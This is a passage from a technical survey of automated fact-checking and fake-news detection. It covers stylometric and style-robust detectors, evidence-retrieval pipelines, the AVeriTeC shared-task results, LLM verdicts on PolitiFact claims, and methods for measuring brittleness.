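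In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested separately whether a detector could identify machine-written text and whether it could identify false text. They used Grover, a language model for news that comes with its own detector. After training on similar examples, the detector could tell with 95% accuracy whether a human-written article ended with a machine-written sentence. To test it on truth, they had Grover add a sentence to news articles answering a question about the story, and labelled the answers true or false by hand. The detector classified 71% of these correctly, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from length, since the false additions tended to be longer, and accuracy fell to 62% on short answers.

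The detector was 53% accurate, close to chance, on *New York Times* articles in which a program had deleted one "not" or "no" and inserted another elsewhere. A single "not" can reverse what a politician said. With ten such changes in an article, accuracy rose only to 65%.

The same experiment also tested two volunteers on the added sentences. One, who had only the text, scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other, who could look things up, scored 0.84. These numbers are rough because they come from one person in each role and about 100 examples, but they suggest that performance was limited by the information in the text rather than by the reader's ability.

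A detector can also learn to treat machine authorship as a sign of falsehood. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors on a mixture of real celebrity news, fake stories by people and fake stories by ChatGPT. The detectors caught 98–100% of ChatGPT's fake stories but only 56–78% of the human ones. Su and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detectors had called 80–93% of the human-written true articles real, but only 24–58% of the paraphrases.

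The training data largely explain this result. They contained machine-written fake news but no machine-written real news, so signs that ChatGPT had written an article were a perfect clue that it was fake. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true articles to the training data, the detectors judged 89–95% of the paraphrases correctly and caught more of the human-written fakes. The bias is therefore avoidable, but detectors trained on machine-written fakes without true machine-written articles will reproduce it. They could then flag accurate stories that a newsroom had tidied with a language model.

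The reverse trick is to make false stories sound respectable. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. All 13 detectors they tested did worse on the rewritten articles. Llama 2, a general language model that they simply asked for a verdict, had the largest drop, 38.3 points of F1.

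Wu and colleagues then built SheepDog, a detector that trains on varied styles. A language model rewrites each training article twice, once in a sober tone such as "objective and professional" and once in a lurid one such as "sensational". Besides the usual cross-entropy, training adds a penalty whenever the detector gives the original and its rewrites different predictions. A smaller component trains the detector to predict reasons why an article is fake, such as a lack of credible sources. These are the macro-F1 scores, in per cent, for RoBERTa and for a SheepDog built on it:

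| Test articles | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN (satire, hoaxes, propaganda) | 82.1 | 52.5 | 85.6 |

The large gain is on LUN, where the two classes differ most in style. Nearly all of it comes from the rewritten training articles, since a version trained without them scored 53.3. GPT-3.5 wrote the rewrites for both training and testing, which might have made the test too easy, but SheepDog still scored 81.9 on LUN when Llama 2 wrote the training rewrites. A doubt about the labels is harder to dismiss, because a true story rewritten in the style of the *National Enquirer* may pick up exaggerations, and a detector that then calls it fake isn't entirely wrong.

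A detector that ignores style, such as SheepDog, still doesn't check facts. One of Wu and colleagues' examples is a fake article claiming that cannabis oil treats cancer. RoBERTa classified the original as fake but two restyled versions as real, while SheepDog classified all three as fake. SheepDog had no access to medical sources, so it must have relied on similarities between the article and fake ones in its training data. It would have much less evidence for detecting an unfamiliar false claim presented in a familiar form.

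### Newer detectors

Larger and more recent models have the same problem. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh and Goyal (2026) asked three language models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, to judge articles from three fake-news collections without any training for the task. The models were far less accurate on restyled articles, and under the strongest attack they did worse than random guessing. Their confidence stayed as high as before, so trusting only the confident verdicts would not have protected a moderator. Nearly all the damage came from sensational and emotional rewrites, and sober ones had little effect.

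These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The leading commercial models are much larger, and the result doesn't establish how they would perform. But it shows that the weakness persists in models newer than those Wu and colleagues tested.

Besides style, detectors can rely on sentiment, topic and perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested how these four cues affect seven detectors, including BERT and a prompted Llama 3, on 14 existing datasets and two new ones. According to the summary in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), the detectors performed much worse when a cue was correlated with the label in training or inserted into the test articles. The later paper suggests that style may also explain why language models misjudge genuine entertainment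 news as fake, since such news often uses a breezy, subjective tone to hold readers' attention.

*Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) proposes a detector for the subtle marks that prompting leaves in machine-written fake news. Even if the detector identifies machine fabrication perfectly, it has no obvious way to catch a false story that its author believed and asked a model to polish.

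### The remedies and what they gain

Most remedies try to break the link between a cue and a label during training. For FEVER, Schuster and colleagues gave each training claim a weight $\alpha_i \geq 0$, which changed its loss from $L_i$ to $(1 + \alpha_i)L_i$. They chose the weights to make phrases such as "did not" about equally common under all three verdicts, mainly by giving more weight to claims in which a phrase appeared without its usual verdict. Reweighting reduced the share of "did not" found in refuted claims from 83% to 35%. On the newly written symmetric pairs, accuracy rose by 3.3 points for BERT and 3.4 for an older network, ESIM. On ordinary FEVER claims, it fell by 1.6 and 4.8 points respectively, as expected if part of the earlier score had come from the cue.

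A stronger method, called a product of experts, uses a claim-only model to capture the cue while training the main verifier. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities and computes the loss from the product. When the wording alone gives the answer, the main verifier has little left to learn, so it learns mostly from claims that require the evidence. Researchers discard the claim-only model after training. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 9.8 points on the symmetric set with this method. That brought BERT to about 66%, far below the roughly 84% that the same verifier scored on ordinary claims.

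The designer has to know that the cue lies in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes that requirement by using a small, weak model to learn the cues, on the theory that a weak model will learn the easy ones on its own. The gain was smaller, from 55.1% to 60.0%.

Zhu and colleagues use much the same idea to make detectors rely less on names. Their system trains one model on the names in a post and another on the whole post, combines the two during training, and then uses only the whole-post model to classify new posts. Across five detectors, macro-F1 rose by between 1.1 and 2.6 points on later Weibo posts and by between 0.1 and 1.1 points on GossipCop articles. In tests on data from a live system, the relative improvement was between 0.6% and 2.6%. These gains are small, and even with them no detector's F1 for fake Weibo posts rose above 0.64.

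Another approach is to change the data. VitaminC, a dataset described in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), pairs a claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, one supporting it and the other contradicting it, so a verifier that reads only the claim cannot get both right. Such pairs make sense only for systems that consult evidence, but training on varied styles can help a classifier that doesn't. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 was more useful for rewriting training articles than for giving verdicts. In *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026), a detector for short news videos performed worse on both test collections without neutral, formal and sensational rewrites of the captions.

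### Where a cheap classifier is still useful

Wording-only classifiers are fast, need no search and can process every post on a platform, so they can help decide what a person should check first. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts are false, and that a classifier flags 80% of the false posts and 20% of the true ones. It flags 160 false posts and 1,960 true ones. These flags are useless as verdicts because more than nine in ten are wrong, but a person who checks the flagged posts first will find that about one in 13 is false, compared with one in 50 overall.

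The arithmetic assumes that the classifier's errors on new posts resemble its errors in testing. Someone who restyles false posts as sober news can move them down the list, where staff may never read them, and a name newly in the news can push accurate posts to the top. A newsroom can limit both problems by having staff check a random sample of unflagged posts. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for researchers: running a simple word-count model on any new dataset before trusting a more sophisticated model.

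## Systems that retrieve evidence before giving a verdict

A classifier that uses only a claim's wording cannot tell a true claim from a false one that reads the same. Most current systems therefore use a retriever to find evidence and a verifier to judge the claim against it. Each step uses only the previous step's output, so later steps usually don't correct an early mistake.

### One claim through the pipeline

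In November 2020 the American congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The claim is part of AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the evidence that annotators found for it. Total emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", a verdict that AVeriTeC adds to the usual three.

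That verdict is debatable, because even if emissions of all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, the total would still have been about 9% lower than in 2007. A system must find evidence of both the fall since 2007 and the rise in 2018 before it can weigh one against the other.

A retrieval system first needs a query. Searching for the claim itself tends to return pages that resemble it, such as speeches about climate policy. Finding the rise takes a query about what happened after 2017. Without one, the later steps receive only the figures for the fall, and even a perfect verifier would label the claim "supported". Akhtar and colleagues report that, for 20 AVeriTeC claims, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6, program-written questions for 9, and the annotators' own questions for 16. The sample is small, and the annotators had the advantage of seeing the published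 fact-check.

The retriever then ranks documents against the query. The oldest method counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. In TF-IDF, the weight of a word is the number of times it occurs in the document multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. If 10 of 1,000 documents contain "greenhouse" and 500 contain "years", a match on "greenhouse" counts for $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ and a match on "years" for only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. BM25, the version that most systems now use, also limits the credit for repetition and for sheer length:

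$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\, \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}.$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is how often word $t$ occurs in document $d$, $\text{idf}(t)$ is the weight for rarity, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. The designer sets the constants $k_1$ and $b$. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word add just under twice as much to the score as one occurrence. Word counting fails when the evidence and the query use different words. The sentence "America's carbon output fell by an eighth" shares no words with the query "reduced greenhouse emissions USA", so its score is zero.

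Embeddings avoid this problem. The retriever computes an embedding $\mathbf{q}$ for the query and $\mathbf{d}$ for each passage, and ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), the sentence about carbon output is (0.8, 0.6) and a football report is (0.8, −0.6), the query's cosine is 0.96 with the sentence and 0 with the football report. This method can fail because passages on the same subject get similar embeddings even when they differ on the detail that matters. A report on Canadian emissions, or on the wrong year, can easily outrank the right one.

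Many systems use BM25 to make a shortlist and embeddings or another neural model to reorder it. This is fast, but the neural model can't recover a passage that BM25 left off the list. A retriever also can't rank text it never received. For AVeriTeC's 2025 test claims, searches returned an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim, but the organisers' software extracted usable text from only 593 of them.

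Next, the system keeps the top $k$ passages, because the verifier can process only a limited amount of text. Suppose $k$ is 2, two news reports on the fall in emissions have cosines of 0.92 and 0.91, and the report on the rise has 0.85. The system keeps the two reports on the fall, which contain the same information, and discards the report that would have changed the verdict. A larger $k$ makes this less likely but adds irrelevant text.

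A verifier can reach the wrong verdict even with a good passage. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) tested three language models on evidence from Google. One claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said that masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching coronavirus. The evidence reported that he had discouraged people from buying and wearing masks in early 2020, and that officials later reversed the advice. All three models labelled the claim false. The reversal doesn't change what he said earlier, so the models may have judged whether masks work instead of what he said. Eldifrawi and colleagues treat the case as a fault in AVeriTeC's older evidence, but the Google passage gives little support for the models' verdict.

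Some systems get a separate verdict for each passage and then combine the verdicts. With a majority vote, nine articles about a fall in emissions would outvote one about a rise, even if all nine repeat the same press release. Many newer systems avoid the vote by giving the verifier all the passages together.

CAAFC, Eldifrawi and colleagues' system, splits a claim into single statements and combines their verdicts with a fixed rule. The claim is false if any statement is false, unverifiable if none is false but at least one is unverifiable, and true otherwise. This works only if the split is accurate. In their own example, "Earth is a blue, flat star" becomes "Earth is blue", "Earth is a star" and "Earth is round". The change from "flat" to "round" is presumably a slip, and the claim still comes out false because the Earth isn't a star. But the same slip with "Earth is a blue, flat planet"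 would produce three true statements, and the system would rate the claim true.

The rule also makes long true claims harder to confirm. If a true claim splits into five statements and the verifier judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, it will judge all five correctly only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. The system would fail to confirm almost a quarter of such claims.

### How AVeriTeC was built

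Michael Schlichtkrull and two colleagues published AVeriTeC in 2023, a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. They built it to test retrieval and verdicts together on claims that people had actually made. Akhtar and colleagues used the same procedure to add 1,000 claims from 2024 for the 2025 edition of a competition based on the dataset.

One annotator reads a published fact-check, picks out the main claim and rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. Another writes questions that help check the claim, answers them using the fact-check and the web, and chooses a verdict. A third sees only the claim, questions and answers, and also chooses a verdict. If the two verdicts match, the claim enters the dataset. If they don't, new annotators repeat the question and verdict steps, and the organisers discard the claim if the new verdicts also differ.

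Comparing the verdicts tests whether the recorded evidence is enough to settle the claim. It also removes some of the claims that are hardest to judge. The entry requirement for annotators was fairly low: they had to get just over half the verdicts right in training. About two-thirds of the claims in the set used for training were refuted, so someone who always answered "refuted" would probably have met that requirement. Two such annotators would also agree with each other, though they would have had to pass tests on other parts of the work.

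The organisers supply a collection of documents for each claim so that every team searches the same material. It contains the gold evidence and the results of many Google searches, limited to pages from before the claim. Some of those searches change a name, date or event in the claim to bring in distracting pages. This is easier than searching the open web in that the gold evidence is always in the collection. The organisers also wrote some of the queries from the annotators' questions and answers, which a newsroom would not have for a new claim.

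### Why a correct verdict is not enough

Annotators labelled 71.9% of the 2025 claims "refuted", so a program could reach that accuracy by always giving that answer. A language model might also reproduce the professional fact-checkers' verdict from its training data. AVeriTeC therefore credits a verdict only when the system also submits adequate evidence.

To measure this, a language model breaks the gold evidence $E$ into a set of single facts, $A_E$, and judges whether the system's evidence $\hat{E}$ supports each one. The evidence score is the share it supports:

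$$s = \frac{1}{|A_E|} \sum_{a \in A_E} \mathbf{1}\big[a \text{ is supported by } \hat{E}\big].$$

The AVeriTeC score is the share of all claims for which the verdict is correct and $s$ is above 0.5. Suppose the evidence on Griffith's claim breaks into four facts: the 2007 total, the 2017 total, the years of decline before 2018 and the rise in 2018. A system that found only the two totals would score exactly 0.5 on evidence and get no credit even if its verdict were right, but a third fact would put it above the threshold. Extra evidence isn't penalized, but only the first ten items count, so a team can't pass the threshold just by submitting everything it finds.

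The measure is better than its predecessor, which compared words and had almost no correlation with human ratings. The new score had a correlation of about 0.40 with the coverage ratings that participants and two volunteers gave to samples of the evidence. That is still a loose match, and Akhtar and colleagues show that the score can be too high or too low. For a claim about teachers' starting salaries in 2010 and 2018, a system's evidence gave £21,500 and £22,000, while the gold evidence gave £21,588 and £23,720. The system's evidence still scored high because the wording was similar. For a claim that foreign journalists in China work freely, a system found a survey reporting harassment and surveillance. A human rater gave this evidence full marks, but its automatic score was low because the gold evidence was about censorship orders. A total over 1,000 claims is therefore more informative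 than the score for a single claim.

### The competition results

Seven teams submitted working systems in 2025. The rules allowed only language models that teams could download and run themselves, on one graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, in an average of no more than a minute per claim. The organisers wanted systems that fact-checking organisations with little money could afford. These are the official results:

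| System | Model giving the verdict | Seconds per claim | Average evidence score | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | Qwen3-14B | 53.7 | 0.48 | 33.2% |
| HUMANE | Qwen3-32B | 29.2 | 0.43 | 27.1% |
| Yellow Flash | Phi-4-14B | 31.7 | 0.41 | 25.3% |
| FZIGOT | Qwen2.5-14B | 18.5 | 0.40 | 24.4% |
| EFC | Phi-4-14B | 7.0 | 0.35 | 20.5% |
| Checkmate | Phi-4-14B | 22.7 | 0.34 | 20.4% |
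| Organisers' baseline | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 0.34 | 20.2% |
| OldJoe | Qwen3-14B | 48.6 | 0.39 | 15.2% |

The winner therefore gave a correct verdict with adequate evidence for about one claim in three. CTU AIC and OldJoe used the same model for their verdicts but scored 33.2% and 15.2%, so the rest of the system matters too. OldJoe compressed its copy of the model to save memory, which may explain part of the gap.

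The winner of the first competition scored 63%, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). The organisers then changed the evidence measure, the test claims and the rules on models, so the drop to 33% doesn't mean that the systems got worse. Model size is probably not the main reason for the drop, because the winning 2025 system's score fell to 26.9% when the organisers put OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o into it. They had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this result is weak evidence of which model is better, but merely allowing commercial models would not have restored the 63%.

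CTU AIC scored 40% on claims about events and properties but only 17% on claims involving numbers, which made up 39% of the test. No system scored above 10% on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". These labels are rare, so never using them barely lowers a team's score, but it would make the system worse for users. In the human evaluation, when raters thought the retrieved evidence was insufficient, the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time.

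The 2026 edition used claims that combine text with images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report that the winning team, HUMANE, scored 54.6%, against 11.4% for the baseline. This score isn't comparable with the 33.2% from 2025 because the 2026 edition allowed commercial models and required the evidence score to exceed only 0.3. HUMANE used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished three claims out of 352 ahead of a team that used the newer Gemini 3 Pro. HUMANE also repaired part of the document collection. Some saved web pages were empty because of login walls, and others contained only menus and cookie notices, so the team downloaded them again with software that controls a browser. This added 24% to the text evidence about the wording of the test claims.

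The automatic score was less reliable than in the previous year. For HUMANE's evidence, its correlation with human ratings of coverage was only 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, while the gold evidence sometimes included an image that the human raters thought unnecessary. Human ratings ranked the teams in largely the same order, so HUMANE's win is more secure than the exact figure of 54.6%.

### False claims with no published counter-evidence

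All these systems depend on retrieving evidence, but Glockner, Hou and Gurevych argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) that many false claims have no counter-evidence to retrieve. Misinformation tends to appear when events are uncertain and reliable information is scarce, and nobody publishes a denial of an invented story until the story exists. In the paper's analysis, professionals refuted most of the false claims in ways that the usual task of finding a contradicting document could not reproduce.

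A professional fact-checker can refute such a claim by challenging the evidence cited for it. Suppose that a post cites a government report as proof that a new vaccine causes strokes. Even if no study has tested whether the vaccine causes strokes, the checker can open the report and find that it never mentions them. The checker can then say that the post misrepresents the report, but not that the vaccine is safe. A retriever that searches for passages about vaccines and strokes would return other studies, and a verifier would compare the claim with those without checking whether the report supports it.

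One difficult case in AVeriTeC is a claim about a tweet in which the Indian television journalist Ravish Kumar appears to attack the AAP, a political party, before elections in Punjab. If Kumar never wrote the tweet, there would be no earlier web page saying so. The annotators could not find out whether he had tweeted about the party, and instead recorded that a politician had once apologised for sharing a video that misrepresented Kumar. One competing system found only that the tweet was "allegedly" his, and answered "supported". A human rater who read the same evidence chose "not enough information". A professional fact-checker could have looked through Kumar's account or asked him.

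Professional fact-checkers consulted an expert in 30% of the fact-checks behind AVeriTeC's 2025 claims and identified the source as satire in nearly 6%. A program that only searches existing documents can't interview an expert, though it may find a published interview with one.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych also surveyed the datasets that existed in 2022. They required realistic evidence to be sufficient to refute the claim and not to come from an existing fact-check of it. None of the datasets met both conditions. They showed that models trained on one large dataset relied on fact-checks that had leaked into the evidence, so testing on such data rewards a system for finding an answer that a journalist has already published.

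AVeriTeC set its rules on dates and sufficient evidence in response to this criticism, but its results show that the criticism does not apply equally to all claims. In its search test, the annotators' questions led to complete evidence on the web for 16 of the 20 claims. Official figures for earlier years, for example, usually exist before a politician misquotes them. The criticism is strongest for rumours, fabricated quotations and breaking news, which are also the claims people most want checked quickly.

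Like professional fact-checkers, CAAFC searches original sources before news reports. For a claim about what a politician tweeted, for example, it looks for the politician's account. But preferring original sources is not enough on its own. Eldifrawi and colleagues discuss Donald Trump's statement in 2025 that the Biden administration had spent millions on making mice transgender. They contrast news reports that called the statement false with primary sources, including expenditure records on the White House website, which they say were interpreted as supporting it. By then, however, Trump's own administration published that website, so its selection and description of the records were not independent of the claim. A checker would still have to find out what each grant had paid for.

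### What language models change

Earlier verifiers learned mainly from labelled pairs of claims and evidence. A large language model also has knowledge from its general training, so it may reach the right verdict when retrieval fails. But nobody can trace a remembered fact to a source, and the model may have learned the test answers during training. Qwen3, the model in the winning 2025 system, had an estimated knowledge cutoff of March 2025, which is later than every claim in the test set. Teams can't score on memory alone because they must also supply evidence, but a remembered verdict can still help once the system has found enough of it.

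Language models can also write better queries. In *HerO at AVeriTeC*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024) had a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim and used them to improve the search. For Griffith's claim, such an article might mention annual totals and the Environmental Protection Agency, terms that real evidence is likely to contain but the claim does not. The invented figures don't have to be right, because the system uses the article only for searching. But if every imaginary article describes a steady decline, the search may miss the rise. HerO came second in the 2024 competition with 57%.

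It is less clear that a system needs to write questions at all. CTU AIC won in 2025 by searching with the claim itself. One language model then produced the questions, answers and verdict together from the retrieved text. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reports that the system ran on a single Nvidia A10 card. The organisers had already used many questions to fill the document collection, so CTU AIC benefited from questions it didn't have to write. Its win therefore doesn't contradict the poor results from claim-only searches on the web.

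A language model can now also decide during the check whether to search again. A system that chooses its next step in this way is called an agent. FIRE and DEFAME are agents built around that decision, and FZIGOT used a simple version of it in the 2025 competition. FZIGOT's program generates several questions, removes near-duplicates, looks for answers and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough evidence", it repeats the process with new questions, up to a fixed limit.

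FZIGOT had the highest score for its questions but came fourth overall, possibly in part because its stopping rule can end the search too early. If the program finds only the fall in American emissions, it will probably answer "supported" and stop before searching for the rise. More searching helps only when the model detects that something is missing, and the human evaluation suggests that systems often fail to do this.

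Two of the 2026 teams also based each new question on earlier answers. One, HUMANE, finished first, and the other finished fifth. Neither compared this approach with writing all the questions at once, so the competition doesn't show whether it helped. The second-place team found that removing the question-answering step from its system saved a lot of computing time and barely affected performance.

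### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tried to separate the effects of reasoning, web search and good evidence. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models received each claim with the name of whoever made it and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information".

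DeVerna and colleagues then repeated the test with help from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which GPT-3.5 had written. An embedding retriever picked the summaries closest to the claim and added them to the prompt. These are the macro-F1 scores over the six ratings for a selection of the models, without summaries and with six of them:

| Model | Type | Without summaries | With summaries |
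|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
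| GPT-4o mini Search | Web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | Web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The standard models did poorly from memory, but a low score here doesn't mean they can't tell true from false. Professional fact-checkers often differ by one step on such scales, and macro-F1 counts a rating that is one step off as simply wrong. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test that merged PolitiFact's ratings into true and false, in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate.

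DeVerna and colleagues compared four reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, with similar standard models, such as o1 with GPT-4o. Macro-F1 rose by 0.12 for o1, 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.01 for o3-mini, and fell by 0.03 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They report an average gain of 0.06, but this covers only the three models that improved. The average over all four is 0.04. The paired models differ in more than reasoning, so these figures are only rough estimates of its effect. A small effect is plausible, because extra steps can't supply a fact the model never learned.

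Web search made a much larger difference for OpenAI's models, adding 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and about 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's, but it slightly lowered the scores of Google's models. The two Gemini models almost never gave a link, so they may have made little use of the search results or failed to find useful ones. Without the summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the same claim in 46% of its answers, and the mini version in 44%. Part of OpenAI's gain therefore came from finding an answer that a professional had already published.

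The curated summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average, but that percentage depends heavily on how low a model started. Llama 3.2 11B gained 351% with nine summaries, from 0.15 to 0.66, while GPT-4o Search gained only 21% but finished at 0.92. A more important limitation is that every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim it described. With six summaries in the prompt, the matching one was among them 98% of the time. The experiment therefore measured how well a model can look up an existing fact-check and copy its verdict, not how well it would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

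GPT-4o made mistakes even when the test was one of lookup. With six summaries in its prompt, it chose the right rating for 86% of claims, although the correct summary was included for nearly all of them. GPT-4o Search gave the "Pants on Fire" rating to only 64% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated that way, partly because the retriever failed more often on these claims. The models were also poor at recognising when the summaries were irrelevant, although the prompt included an instruction to answer "not enough information" in those cases.

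Lookup is still useful because politicians repeat themselves, and in 2014 Vlachos and Riedel found matching new statements to old fact-checks the most promising approach. But DeVerna and colleagues go further, concluding that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not how they reason over it. Summaries without the verdicts would have tested that better, although a summary of a finished fact-check still reveals most of the reasoning. A stronger test would supply only the sources that PolitiFact's reporters used and block PolitiFact's articles from web search.

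The sources that OpenAI's search models cited also leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues measured this by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared each website more on Twitter, so the measure describes a site's audience and not necessarily its content. The lean remained when they excluded PolitiFact. Nearly 99% of the citations were to sites that the rating company NewsGuard considers generally credible, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

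All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The 2026 AVeriTeC competition gives some idea of how later models perform, although it used different claims and a different score. The system with Gemini 3 Pro gave a correct verdict with adequate evidence for 57% of the refuted claims and 63% of the supported ones. It did so for only 5% of the claims labelled "not enough evidence", or about one claim out of 21.

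## How brittleness is measured

A fact-checking system is brittle if it performs much worse after a change it should be able to handle, such as a new subject, a later date or a rewording. Researchers measure this by comparing the system's score under ordinary conditions with its score after the change. The comparison is rarely clear, because something else nearly always changes at the same time.

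### Changing the test claims

Researchers usually score a classifier on a random split of a collection, training on most of the items and testing on the rest. Posts about the same event then appear in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can do well by recognising near-copies. In a chronological split, researchers train on older items and test on newer ones. *It's about Time* (2023) found that random splits overstated the performance of every rumour detector it compared.

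But the later items may also come from different publishers, include a different share of false claims or be harder to classify. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) therefore also describes a backward split, which trains on newer posts and tests on older ones. If accuracy falls in both directions, harder new posts can't be the whole explanation. Neither split controls for what a language model already learned about the later events in its general training.

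Another design keeps a whole topic or source out of the training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, collected 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers to test six kinds of change separately: time, event, topic, publisher, political leaning and type of misinformation. Their test of time uses only publishers that appear in the training data, which separates the effect of time from that of new publishers. When they hold out conspiracy sites, they split the reliable articles between training and test data as usual, which keeps the share of unreliable articles about the same. The kinds of change still overlap somewhat because publishers favour certain topics. Each article's label is its publisher's rating, which doesn't show whether the article itself is false.

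Training on one dataset and testing on another is the harshest design and the hardest to interpret. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained classifiers on ISOT, a widely used collection of news articles, and tested them on the political statements in Liar. The datasets differ in their sources, their average length (415 words in ISOT and 18 in Liar) and the meaning of their labels. ISOT's labels depend on who published an article, while Liar's are PolitiFact ratings, which Verma merged into two classes. The classifiers did little better than chance on Liar, which is good evidence that they had not learned a general way of recognising falsehood, but the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the failure.

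### Finding out what a verdict depends on

The accuracy of a claim-only model, such as the BERT model that Schuster and colleagues trained without evidence, needs to be compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common verdict. On the FEVER dataset, BERT was right 62% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict was right 33% of the time. On the FEVEROUS dataset, the figures were 58% for a claim-only model and 56% for the most common verdict, according to *FEVEROUS* (2021). The wording of a claim therefore reveals much less about the verdict in FEVEROUS than in FEVER.

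Verma ran an even simpler check by giving a classifier only the subject field attached to each ISOT article. The classifier labelled every test article correctly, because the real and fake articles never share a subject.

A claim-only score may be high because the dataset was carelessly designed, because a large language model remembers the facts, or because some kinds of wording are more common in false claims, even outside the dataset. The baseline doesn't distinguish between these causes. A low score also doesn't prove that the full system uses its evidence well.

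Minimally edited pairs, such as those in VitaminC, test that more directly. Its annotators took a Wikipedia sentence before and after a revision and wrote one claim to fit each version. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) explains that they avoided copying figures where possible. A claim might mention "more than" some number of coronavirus cases, so that a verifier has to compare two numbers rather than just match them.

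When a test pairs the same claim with two pieces of evidence, one supporting it and one refuting it, a verifier that ignores the evidence gives the same verdict both times. It gets 50% if researchers score each verdict separately, but zero if they give credit only when both are right. The stricter scoring is therefore a better measure of whether a verifier uses the evidence.

Researchers also have to keep near-identical claims on the same side of the split between training and test data. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the other four. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out that this separates the members of a pair four times in five. A model that has learned the verdict for "founded in 1971" will then tend to repeat it for "founded in 1991", where it is wrong, and may score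 below chance. Even with careful splitting, pairs cover only the facts that somebody chose to edit.

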